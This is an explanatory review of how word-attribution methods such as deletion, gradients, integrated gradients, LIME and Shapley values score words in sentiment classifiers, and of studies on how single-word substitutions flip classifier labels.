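An attribution is a score for how much one word contributes to a classifier's output. Software often shows attributions as a heatmap, with stronger colours on the words that contribute more. Changing the word with the highest attribution seems like a shortcut for testing edits.

There are several ways to compute attributions, and they can disagree even about whether a word raises or lowers the score. A text of two words is enough to show this. Suppose a classifier returns these sentiment scores:

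| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| good | 1 |
| not | −0.2 |
| not good | −0.8 |

How much does "good" contribute to the −0.8?

### Deletion

Deletion, also called occlusion or leave-one-out, removes one word and measures the change. If f(x) is the score of the text and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, the attribution is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ).

For "good" this gives −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6, and for "not" −0.8 − 1 = −1.8. Deletion measures what a word adds when all the other words are present, and its baseline is the same text without that word. "Good" gets a negative attribution because "not good" scores lower than "not" alone. The two attributions add up to −2.4, three times the actual score of "not good".

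*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses the probability of the predicted label instead of the sentiment score. A positive attribution then means the word supports the predicted label, whichever label it is. In "not good", "good" would support the negative label.

### Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which a neural classifier's output changes when the numbers in a word's embedding change slightly. If eᵢ is the embedding of word i, gradient times input is

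aᵢ = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. It estimates how much the score would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the score kept changing at its current rate. The implied baseline is therefore an embedding of zeros. The method needs only one pass forward through the classifier and one back, while deletion needs a separate run for every word. Feng and colleagues used it as a fast substitute for deletion and report that it selected the same words for removal.

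To apply it to "not good", we need scores for words that are only partly present. Let g and n be the strengths of "good" and "not", from 0 to 1. The simplest function that fits all four scores is

f = g − 0.2n − 1.6gn.

At full strength, the gradient is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for "good" and −0.2 − 1.6 = −1.8 for "not", the same scores that deletion gives. The two methods agree because this function is a straight line in each variable. Real classifiers are usually curved, so the two methods can give different scores.

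Gradient attributions are most misleading where the curve flattens out, which is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The probability of the positive label saturates too. The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.007 at 0.993, so every word in a clearly positive review gets a tiny attribution. Using the logit instead removes this flattening, but not any that happens earlier in the network.

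Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The formula gives an attribution for each number in a word's embedding, and the word's attribution is their sum. For text, the baseline can be embeddings of zeros. The method measures how much each word contributes as all the words go from absent to fully present at the same rate. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output. In "not good", the attribution of "good" is the average of 1 − 1.6α over the path, which is 0.2, and the attribution of "not" is −1.0.

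These two add up to −0.8. Integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the score for the text minus the score for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it makes the choice of baseline important. If the baseline is all zero embeddings and the classifier gives it a positive probability of 0.7, a text that scores 0.6 gets a total of −0.1, even though its label is positive. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero.

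### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove random words from a text many times, score all the incomplete copies z, and fit a plain sum of word weights, g, to those scores. The best weights minimize

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

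D is the distance between the copy and the full text, and σ sets how quickly distant copies lose influence. LIME finds the word weights that best imitate the classifier near this text, and its baseline is the whole set of incomplete copies. It usually reports only a limited number of words. It also treats a text as a bag of words, so both uses of "good" in "The food was good, the service was not good" share one weight.

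If all four versions of "not good" count equally, the best weights are 0.2 for "good" and −1.0 for "not", plus a constant of 0.4. The imitation then gives "not good" a score of −0.4, but the real score is −0.8. If versions nearer the full text count more, with the full text counting 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, "good" gets −0.28 and "not" gets −1.48. The sign of "good" therefore depends on a setting that most users never look at. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin warn that there may be no faithful sum of word weights if the classifier is far from linear near the text, and they suggest telling the user how well the imitation fits.

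Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to classifiers under the name SHAP. If F is the set of all words in the text and S is any subset that leaves out word i, then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

summed over all such subsets. This is the average amount that the word adds to the score over every order in which the words could arrive. If "good" comes first, it adds 1, and "not" then adds −1.8. If "not" comes first, it adds −0.2, and "good" then adds −0.6. The averages are 0.2 for "good" and −1.0 for "not".

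The baseline here is the classifier's output for the empty text. SHAP instead uses the classifier's average output and treats an absent word as unknown, usually by averaging over words that could have stood there. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, an absent feature gets zero, and a word's attribution never falls if its contribution rises or stays the same in every context. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee these properties. Kernel SHAP changes the weights in LIME's regression so that it fits the full and the empty text exactly and returns Shapley values. An exact calculation for a 20-word text would require running the classifier on about a million subsets of the words, so in practice programs sample them.

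Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on "not good" but not in general. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller along the whole path, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that certain conditions are satisfied only by integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy. These proofs don't establish whether the conditions are the right ones for predicting the effect of an edit.

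### Why the methods disagree about "good"

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word scored alone | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Deletion | −0.6 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Gradient times input | −0.6 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| LIME, nearer copies count more | −0.28 | −1.48 | −1.76 |
| Shapley values | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

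(The LIME sums leave out the constant, which is 0.4 in the first case and 1.07 in the second.)

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Adding "good" raises the score when it stands alone and lowers it when "not" is already there. The function f = g − 0.2n − 1.6gn has three parts: 1 for "good", −0.2 for "not" and an interaction of −1.6 for the pair. Deletion assigns the whole interaction to each word, so it counts the interaction twice. Shapley values split it equally between the two words, which leaves "good" with 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

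Reporting the interaction separately lets readers calculate the effect of deleting either word. Deleting "not" removes its own −0.2 and the interaction of −1.6, so the score rises by 1.8 to 1. Deleting "good" removes its own 1 and the same interaction, so the score rises by 0.6 to −0.2.

The Shapley values alone are not enough to answer these questions. A bag-of-words classifier with a weight of 0.2 for "good" and −1.0 for "not" would have the same Shapley values, and so the same heatmap, as the classifier that handles negation. But it only gives "not" a fixed negative weight, so deleting the word would raise its score to just 0.2.

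The drawback of interaction terms is that there are so many of them. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs of words and 1,140 groups of three, and phrases such as "not very good" require terms for groups of three.

### Concentration

Some classifiers rely mostly on one word in a text, while others use many. One measure of this is the top word's share of the total absolute attribution:

share = max |aᵢ| / Σ |aⱼ|.

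Another is entropy. If pᵢ is word i's share of the total, entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy of the attribution scores is 0 bits when one word has all the attribution and log₂ n bits when n words have equal amounts, or about 4.3 bits for 20 words.

The attribution method can affect both how concentrated the scores are and which word gets the largest share. With Shapley values, "not" gets 83% of the attribution in "not good", and the entropy is 0.65 bits. With deletion, "not" gets 75%, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. When each word is scored alone, the largest share is again 83%, but it belongs to "good".

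Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, provide indirect evidence for sentiment. They trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, erased single words, and measured the relative increase in −log P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The table gives the average increase for some strong words.

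| Network | Five-label accuracy on sentences | "greatest" | "worst" | "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 45.3% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| LSTM reading in one direction | 50.1% | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 52.6% | 9.5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |

The more accurate networks responded more strongly to losing a single sentiment word, so relying heavily on one word is not a fault in itself. However, the scale exaggerates the effect on confident predictions. The highest score, 104 for "masterpiece", corresponds to a fall in probability from 0.99 to about 0.35, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 would score only about 2.

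### Faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the classifier actually relied on. It is plausible if people find it convincing, which is a separate matter. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted label and r the words that the explanation picks out as important. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

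sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those words should change the prediction little. The formulas in *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) follow this convention, but the surrounding text reverses it.

DeYoung and colleagues tested a BERT-based classifier on film reviews, which average 774 tokens. They took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens from each ranking and averaged the results. They also measured how well each ranking matched the passages people had marked as evidence.

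| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME had the best faithfulness scores but agreed with people less than any other method except the random ranking. A heatmap that highlights sensible words may therefore be a poor guide to the classifier. Even 0.187 is fairly low, given that the largest cut removed half of each review. Long reviews repeat their verdict, so the remaining words often still convey it.

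Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how a method ranks the words. Deletion and Shapley values both rank "not" above "good" in "not good", so they would get identical scores on both measures, although they disagree on the sign of "good". Another measure compares the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′). Deletion fails it here because its attributions sum to −2.4, while the difference is −0.8. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, any method with completeness passes automatically, so the test is of little use for evaluating integrated gradients or Shapley values.

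Removing words also produces texts unlike any in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop simply because the input is strange. Comprehensiveness also depends on how the words are removed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested attributions on 100 examples from a task about how two sentences relate. Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.658 when the researchers deleted words and 0.584 when they replaced them with a mask token. Comprehensiveness figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both removed words in the same way. The ranking of methods was steadier than the figures, and LIME and the Shapley methods beat single-word deletion under both ways of removing words.

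### Does changing the top word change the score?

A word's deletion attribution is, by definition, the effect of deleting it, but that effect may not be large enough to flip the label. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) measured how often redacting a word flips the label. They prompted two models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, to classify the sentiment of tweets. For each tweet, they found the word whose replacement with "REDACTED" most lowered the probability of the predicted label. Redacting that word flipped the label in 34.2% of 1,000 tweets for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model.

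If a classifier has only two labels and redacting the most influential word doesn't flip the label, redacting any other single word won't either. So for about two thirds of the tweets, the label did not depend on any one word.

Deletion and Shapley values can both mislead someone who is choosing a single word to edit, and redundant sentiment words are one likely reason. Suppose a text scores 1 if it contains "funny", "clever" or both, and 0 if it contains neither. When both words are present, deletion gives each an attribution of 0, even though deleting both lowers the score by 1. Shapley values give each word 0.5, the joint highest attribution in the text, but deleting either one alone changes nothing. To avoid this problem, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) builds its main minimal pairs from SST-2 sentences with exactly one sentiment word,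 because a second one would keep "carrying sentiment" after the first was gone.

Most edits replace or insert a word, and attributions are a weaker guide to those edits than to deletions. Suppose "good" scores 0.8, "very good" 0.9 and "fairly good" 0.6. Deleting "very" lowers the score by 0.1, which is its deletion attribution, but replacing it with "fairly" lowers the score by 0.3. Doi and colleagues also had the models replace the most influential word with one that should reverse the sentiment, such as "love" for "hate". This flipped 43.5% of the larger model's labels, while redaction flipped 30.4%. The two rates were almost the same for the smaller model.

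Attribution methods score only the words already in a text, so they give no score to a word that an edit would insert. For example, the one-word text "good" has a score of 1, all of it attributed to that word. Deleting "good" lowers the score by 1, but adding "not" lowers it by 1.8. A heatmap of the original text cannot show this larger effect, so testing for negation or hedging requires editing the text.

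Attributions are more useful for finding out why a classifier got a text wrong. Li and colleagues searched for words whose removal made the correct label more probable and found several kinds of context that the network had misread.

| Word | Context | Correct label | Change in −log P when erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| revelatory | praise for one actor in a film described as flat | negative | −90% |
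| lacks | a film that makes up for what it lacks | positive | −88% |
| enjoying | "i should be enjoying this" | negative | −81% |
| best | lowering expectations is the best way to enjoy the film | negative | −80% |

In the third row, the LSTM apparently counted "enjoying" as praise despite "should", the same problem that SO-CAL addresses with irrealis blocking.

### Input reduction

Input reduction, a method from Feng and colleagues, deletes words cumulatively instead of testing each deletion separately on the full text. It removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of those that remain, and repeats this for as long as the predicted label stays the same. If attributions worked as people expect, the most meaningful words would be left at the end.

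The reduced inputs were often nonsense. One model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced questions in that task averaged 2.3 words. People scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 32 on the reduced ones, while the model's answers stayed the same because the reduction was designed to preserve them.

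Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training rewards a model for high confidence on real sentences and never teaches it to give low confidence on fragments. They also found that the attributions themselves were unstable. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in a single step, after they removed only the word then ranked least important. An attribution applies only to the exact text it was computed for, and a small edit can change the attributions of all the other words even when it hardly changes the output.

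The main experiments covered reading comprehension, inference between sentences, and questions about images. For sentiment, the paper reports only that the results were similar and gives no figures. The finding is also less alarming for sentiment, since a review reduced to "masterpiece" still lets a reader infer the label, although a reduction to "the" would be a real fault. For sentiment too, high confidence after most words are removed does not show that those words were irrelevant in the full text, since they could include "not".

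### The dispute over attention weights

Many neural classifiers compute attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector counts in a weighted average. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like attribution scores, and for several years researchers often presented them that way. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation with LSTM classifiers and made two arguments against it.

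One study first used rank correlation to compare attention weights with other attributions. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, attention had a correlation of about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with deletion. On longer film reviews from IMDb, the figures were 0.37 and about 0.30. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words before applying attention, the correlation with gradients was between 0.65 and 0.69. In an LSTM, the vector at each word already contains information about its neighbours, so a high attention weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the word itself matters.

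Jain and Wallace's second argument was that very different weights can produce the same prediction. For one negative review, the trained network put most weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the probability at 0.01. They argue that it is misleading to present either set of weights as the reason for the prediction if both lead to the same output.

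Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the second argument. The network learned its attention together with its other parts, so weights set by hand for one review do not belong to any trained model. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so there are many ways to combine 179 numbers into one. They also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

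To test whether attention weights contain real information, researchers gave them to a simple network that sees each word without its context. They did the same with weights from an adversarial network trained to keep the original predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Weights given to the simple network | Treebank | IMDb |
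|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM's attention | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped and the adversarial weights hurt, so learned attention is not arbitrary. But the benefit was small on the Treebank. Even in the LSTM, equal weights scored 0.822 on that dataset, compared with 0.831 for learned weights.

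*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, expects that the debate over attention will not end soon. But the points both sides accept are enough to make attention a poor choice for predicting the effect of edits. Attention weights correlate only modestly with the effect of deleting a word, and because they are never negative, they cannot show whether a word raises or lowers the score. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants a faithful measure of word importance would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose.

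### Prompted models and their stated reasons

A prompted model that returns only a label provides no gradients or probabilities. Deletion still works, but if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, a word's score can only show whether deleting it flips the label. Based on the figures from Doi and colleagues, every word would then score zero in about two thirds of tweets. LIME can also work with labels alone.

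If the answers vary, a researcher can ask many times and use the share of positive answers as the score. A 20-word text needs 21 versions, so getting 30 answers for each would take 630 requests. The difference between two shares would still have a standard error of up to 0.13, which is too large to detect the effect of most hedges.

Prompting the model to name the word that mattered takes much less computation. Doi and colleagues did this and then redacted the named word, which flipped the label in 12.4% of tweets for the smaller model and 13.4% for the larger one. Redacting the best possible word in each tweet would have flipped 34.2% and 30.4%, respectively. The named words therefore flipped the label a little over a third as often as the best possible words for the smaller model and 44% as often for the larger one.

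Doi and colleagues improved the explanations by training the models on 50,000 examples in which the stated word was the one with the largest deletion effect. On new tweets, the flip rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger one. Training on correct sentiment labels instead left the rates almost unchanged, at 12.6% and 14.1%. A model can evidently learn to report which word matters most to its answer, but not just by learning to classify sentiment.

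Tulu-2 is an old model, and other studies are more favourable. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's attributions for sentiment did about as well as deletion and LIME on faithfulness measures, but picked out quite different words. This can happen when a text has redundant sentiment words, because several choices can be equally good. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is not specific to sentiment, found that reading a model's explanation made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points better at predicting its behaviour. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation can improve predictions by revealing a general criterion, even if it names a word whose removal would not flip the label.

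*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on both the explanations and the tests. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so one flipped prediction is weak evidence, and just asking for an explanation can change the prediction.

The most useful test for minimal edits is the one used in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which inserts something into a text and counts the explanation as faithful if it mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the decision. This works well for "not" but is too strict for hedges. A hedge can lower the probability of the positive label without changing the label, and a model that truthfully mentioned the hedge would then count as unfaithful.

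A user can also ask the model for a counterfactual, a small edit predicted to reverse the model's own label, and then submit the edited text to check it. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends this over asking for important words. It found that the words its three models picked often matched human judgement but did not reliably show how the models decided, while counterfactuals could be highly faithful, provided that someone checked each one, which takes a single extra request. In tests by Doi and colleagues, before any training, the models' one-word counterfactuals reversed the label in only 17.3% and 30.3% of cases.

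## How far a single substituted word can move a classifier

The edits in the tests so far came from people, templates and language models, but finding the largest effect one word can have requires trying every word in every position. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) did this in *Single Word Change is All You Need* for two BERT classifiers, one trained on single-sentence film reviews and the other on news articles.

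### Flip capability and robustness

Xu and colleagues start with the texts that a classifier labels correctly. They take one word from its vocabulary and substitute it for each word of a text in turn. If at least one of these substitutions changes the label, the word can flip that text. A word's flip capability, κ, is the share of texts it can flip. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the text.

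The two measures are closely related. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if word j can flip text i and 0 if it cannot. With n texts and m words,

κⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

ρ = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − Aᵢⱼ) = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ κⱼ.

The 1s in the double sum add up to nm, so dividing by nm gives the first term. The rest is the sum of all the flips divided by nm, which is the average of κ over the words. Robustness is therefore one minus the average flip capability.

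One small example is a classifier that labels a text positive if it has more positive than negative words, and negative otherwise. It labels all three of these texts correctly.

| Text | Label | Substituting "terrible" | Substituting "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superb film | positive | flips ("A terrible film") | flips ("A table film") |
| Funny and clever | positive | flips ("Funny and terrible") | no flip |
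| A dull film | negative | no flip | no flip |
| **Flip capability** | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The average flip capability is 1/2, so robustness is 1 − 1/2 = 50%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since three of the six pairs have no flip.

Both measures are based on the most damaging position for the substituted word. Replacing "and" in "funny and clever" with "terrible" would not change the label, because the text still has more positive words than negative ones, but the text counts as flipped because a substitution at another position changes the label. This makes κ much larger than the chance that a random substitution causes a flip. If a word can flip the label of a 20-word review from only one position, putting it in a random position would flip the label one time in 20.

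### Results for film reviews

Xu and colleagues found that 95% of the words in the vocabulary could flip the classifier's label on at least 12.4% of film reviews, and the top 0.1% could flip about 49%. The average word could flip 16.2% of the reviews, which corresponds to a robustness of 83.8%. The news classifier was more robust, at 90.9%: 95% of words could flip at least 6.5% of the articles, and the top 0.1% could flip about 39%. The exact calculation for film reviews took 115 hours on one graphics processor.

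A robustness of 83.8% is an average over a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, so on average about 3,200 different words could flip a review's label. It doesn't show how many reviews have a label that no single word can flip. In a separate test on new reviews, Xu and colleagues chose one substitution for each review and flipped the labels of 93.5% of those that BERT had labelled correctly. They counted only edited reviews that an automatic measure rated as similar to the original.

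Elsewhere, the paper reports a robustness of 86.4% for the same classifier. That figure comes from a faster search, which tries the most promising substitutions and stops after a long run of failures. The search can miss flips but can't count false ones, so its result is an upper limit on robustness. It put the average flip capability at 13.6%, compared with 16.2% from the exact calculation, so it found about 84% of the flips if both used the same reviews. The two sets of reviews were at least similar in size, since the estimate used 1,000 and the exact calculation's time of 415 seconds per review also implies about 1,000.

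For other classifiers, the paper gives only estimates. The table shows those for film reviews.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robustness, training reviews | Robustness, new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 85.9% | 85.6% | 72.7% |
| BERT | 87.7% | 86.4% | 77.2% |
| RoBERTa | 89.6% | 87.6% | 79.0% |

All three were 9 to 13 percentage points less robust on new reviews than on reviews from their training data. The headline figure of 83.8% comes from training reviews, so it probably overstates how robust BERT is in use.

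In the paper, each word in the 0.1% of the vocabulary that flips the most reviews can flip almost half of them. Chandler (2025) misstates this result in an MIT news report, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, writing that these words could account for almost half of all the flips. Even if each of them could flip every review, they would account for only 0.1/16.2, or about 0.6%, of all the flips.

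The ten words most capable of flipping the classifier's label for film reviews were mostly negative ones such as "never". For news, seven of the ten were related to technology, and "Linux" alone could flip the label of 49% of the articles. Xu and colleagues argue that one word does not turn a sports or business story into a technology story, so the classifier must have learned a superficial association. That argument is weaker for sentiment, where one word often changes the correct label.

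### Flips that are not errors

Neither measure accounts for what the edited text means. If "terrible" replaces "superb" in "The acting is superb", the label should change, but both measures count the change against the classifier. A perfect classifier would therefore have a robustness below 100%, while one that labelled every text positive would score exactly 100%, because the calculation would include only the positive texts, and no word could flip any of them. Reducing oversensitivity raises robustness, but so does increasing undersensitivity, so a training method that raises it, such as the one in the same paper, could be making a classifier better or just less responsive.

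A substitution also deletes a word. In the small example, "table" flips "A superb film" only because it overwrites "superb", and any other neutral word would do the same. Real classifiers probably behave similarly with reviews that have only one sentiment word. Xu and colleagues did not test this inference from the definition, but it would explain why 95% of the vocabulary, most of which presumably has little to do with sentiment, can flip at least 12.4% of the reviews.

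Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. The corresponding figure for news is only 6.5%, perhaps because a news article usually contains several words that reveal its topic. Xu and colleagues also removed each of the ten most capable words from training reviews that contained it. For eight of the ten, accuracy fell from close to 100% but stayed above 70%, so removing a single word was sometimes enough to change the label. But removing "never" can change the sentiment for readers too, so some of those changes were probably correct.

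A direct test would replace each word of a review with a blank and count the reviews that flip. If 12% of them did, about 37 points of a word's 49% flip capability would come from its own meaning, compared with only about 4 of the average word's 16.2 points. If overwriting is the main cause, unrelated neutral words should also flip mostly the same reviews. The exact calculation recorded which words flipped which reviews, so the data needed to check this already exist.

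### One-word changes in earlier tests

An adversarial example is a text edited so that a classifier mislabels it, although readers should judge it as before. Several programs search for such examples by changing words until the label flips. They can change as many words as necessary, but Xu and colleagues noticed that many of the programs' successful examples differed from the original by only one word. The table shows the results of three programs on the BERT film-review classifier. The last column is the product of the other two.

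| Program | Reviews flipped | Share of those with one changed word | Reviews flipped by one changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 27.5% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 59.6% |

These programs did not minimize the number of words they changed, so even the 59.6% for CLARE is a low estimate of how many reviews one word can flip. For news articles, only 17% to 39% of the successful examples had a single changed word.

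Substituting a single word can also change a misinformation classifier's prediction. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that most successful adversarial examples needed only one substitution, whether the classifier was an LSTM, BERT or RoBERTa. Among examples with one to three changes, the LSTM was the most vulnerable and RoBERTa the least.

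A count of adversarial examples, unlike κ and ρ, is supposed to exclude edits that change the correct label. To check this, Xu and colleagues took 100 film reviews for which TextFooler, CLARE and their own one-word method had all flipped the classifier's prediction, and asked two people whether the original label still applied to each edited version. The raters agreed that it did in 69% of cases for TextFooler, 83% for CLARE and 93% for the one-word method.

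If the 93% held for all the reviews that their method flipped, one word could cause a real error in about 87% of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. Several details make that figure uncertain:

- The raters saw a proposed label and could answer "agree", "not sure" or "disagree". Suggesting a label may encourage people to accept it, while counting "not sure" as a failure works in the other direction.
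- The 100 reviews were ones that all three methods could flip, so they may have been unusually easy to flip without changing the sentiment.
- The two raters gave different answers about one time in five.

The 93% figure also doesn't apply to the flips counted in κ and ρ. The one-word method picked the edited version that best combined similarity to the original with fluent wording, while κ and ρ include every flip, even "A table film".

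### The dispute over meaning

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and claimed that its edits preserve the meaning, the grammar and the label that people would give. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether the edited reviews preserved the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum. In one film review, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike".

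They then ran TextFooler again with stricter automatic checks. Replacement words had to be closer in meaning to the words they replaced, the whole text had to stay closer to the original, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The table gives the share of texts for which TextFooler changed BERT's classification.

| Texts | Original checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (single sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
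| Film reviews (long, from IMDb) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |

Raters' average scores for the edits now ranged from 3.94 for Yelp to 4.18 for the single sentences. Most of the fall in success came from the check on individual words. With that check removed and the other two still in place, TextFooler flipped 52.9% of the single sentences, compared with only 11.6% when the grammar check was removed instead.

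Some of the remaining flips are clearly classifier errors. In one clear case of oversensitivity, the label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed when "films" replaced "film", though no reader would see a change in sentiment.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, went further and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful adversarial examples do not preserve meaning. They tested TextFooler and three other programs on Yelp reviews and news articles. Raters saw each changed word with a few words of context and scored, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's changes averaged at least 5, "somewhat agree", compared with 3% to 13% for the other programs.

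The 96% to 99% is much higher than these ratings alone would suggest, because most examples have several changed words and Hauser and colleagues require all of them to be acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable changes and p(i) the share of examples with i changed words, they estimate

share of valid examples ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, an example has a 24% chance of being valid if one word was changed, 6% if two were, and about 1% if three were. For one-word examples, 24% is therefore a better estimate than TextFooler's published average of about 4%, which comes from the same ratings. The chance is still low, and it may be somewhat higher or lower than 24% if the words changed in those examples differ from the rest.

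Hauser and colleagues also point out that the strict cutoffs used by Morris and colleagues reject many substitutions that raters had accepted. Part of the drop from 86.6% to 10.6% therefore comes from excluding legitimate edits. The share of film reviews that TextFooler could flip without changing the meaning is probably somewhere between these two figures, but neither group measured it.

The studies disagree partly because they asked raters different questions. Hauser and colleagues asked whether an edit preserved the meaning, while Xu and colleagues asked whether the label still applied. Replacing "superb" with "good" changes a review's meaning but leaves it positive, so raters could correctly answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Therefore, 69% of TextFooler's edited reviews may have kept their label even if far fewer kept their exact meaning.

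A classifier that returns only a label makes an error if it switches from positive to negative when "good" replaces "superb". The change in meaning matters more when the classifier returns a degree of positivity, because that score should fall somewhat after the edit.

The wording of the question put to raters probably matters as well. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning. TextFooler's edited film reviews scored 3.93 out of 5 when Xu and colleagues asked about similarity, and 3.37 when Morris and colleagues asked about meaning. The two groups did not rate the same examples, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

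### Prompted models

Xu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned classifiers. The exact calculation would be impractical for most prompted models because it tries every word in the vocabulary at every position in the review. A 20-word review and a 20,000-word vocabulary give 400,000 edited versions, so 1,000 reviews would take 400 million requests. Testing a sample of 50 words on 100 reviews of that length would take only 100,000 requests, but it could easily miss the words most capable of changing the classification.

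The evidence on prompted models is less direct. Otmakhova and colleagues found that prompted models were more robust than fine-tuned classifiers on sentiment for every type of edit they tested, but they used ordinary edits and did not look for the most damaging word. Doi and colleagues targeted the most influential word in each tweet, but they either removed it or made replacements meant to reverse the sentiment.

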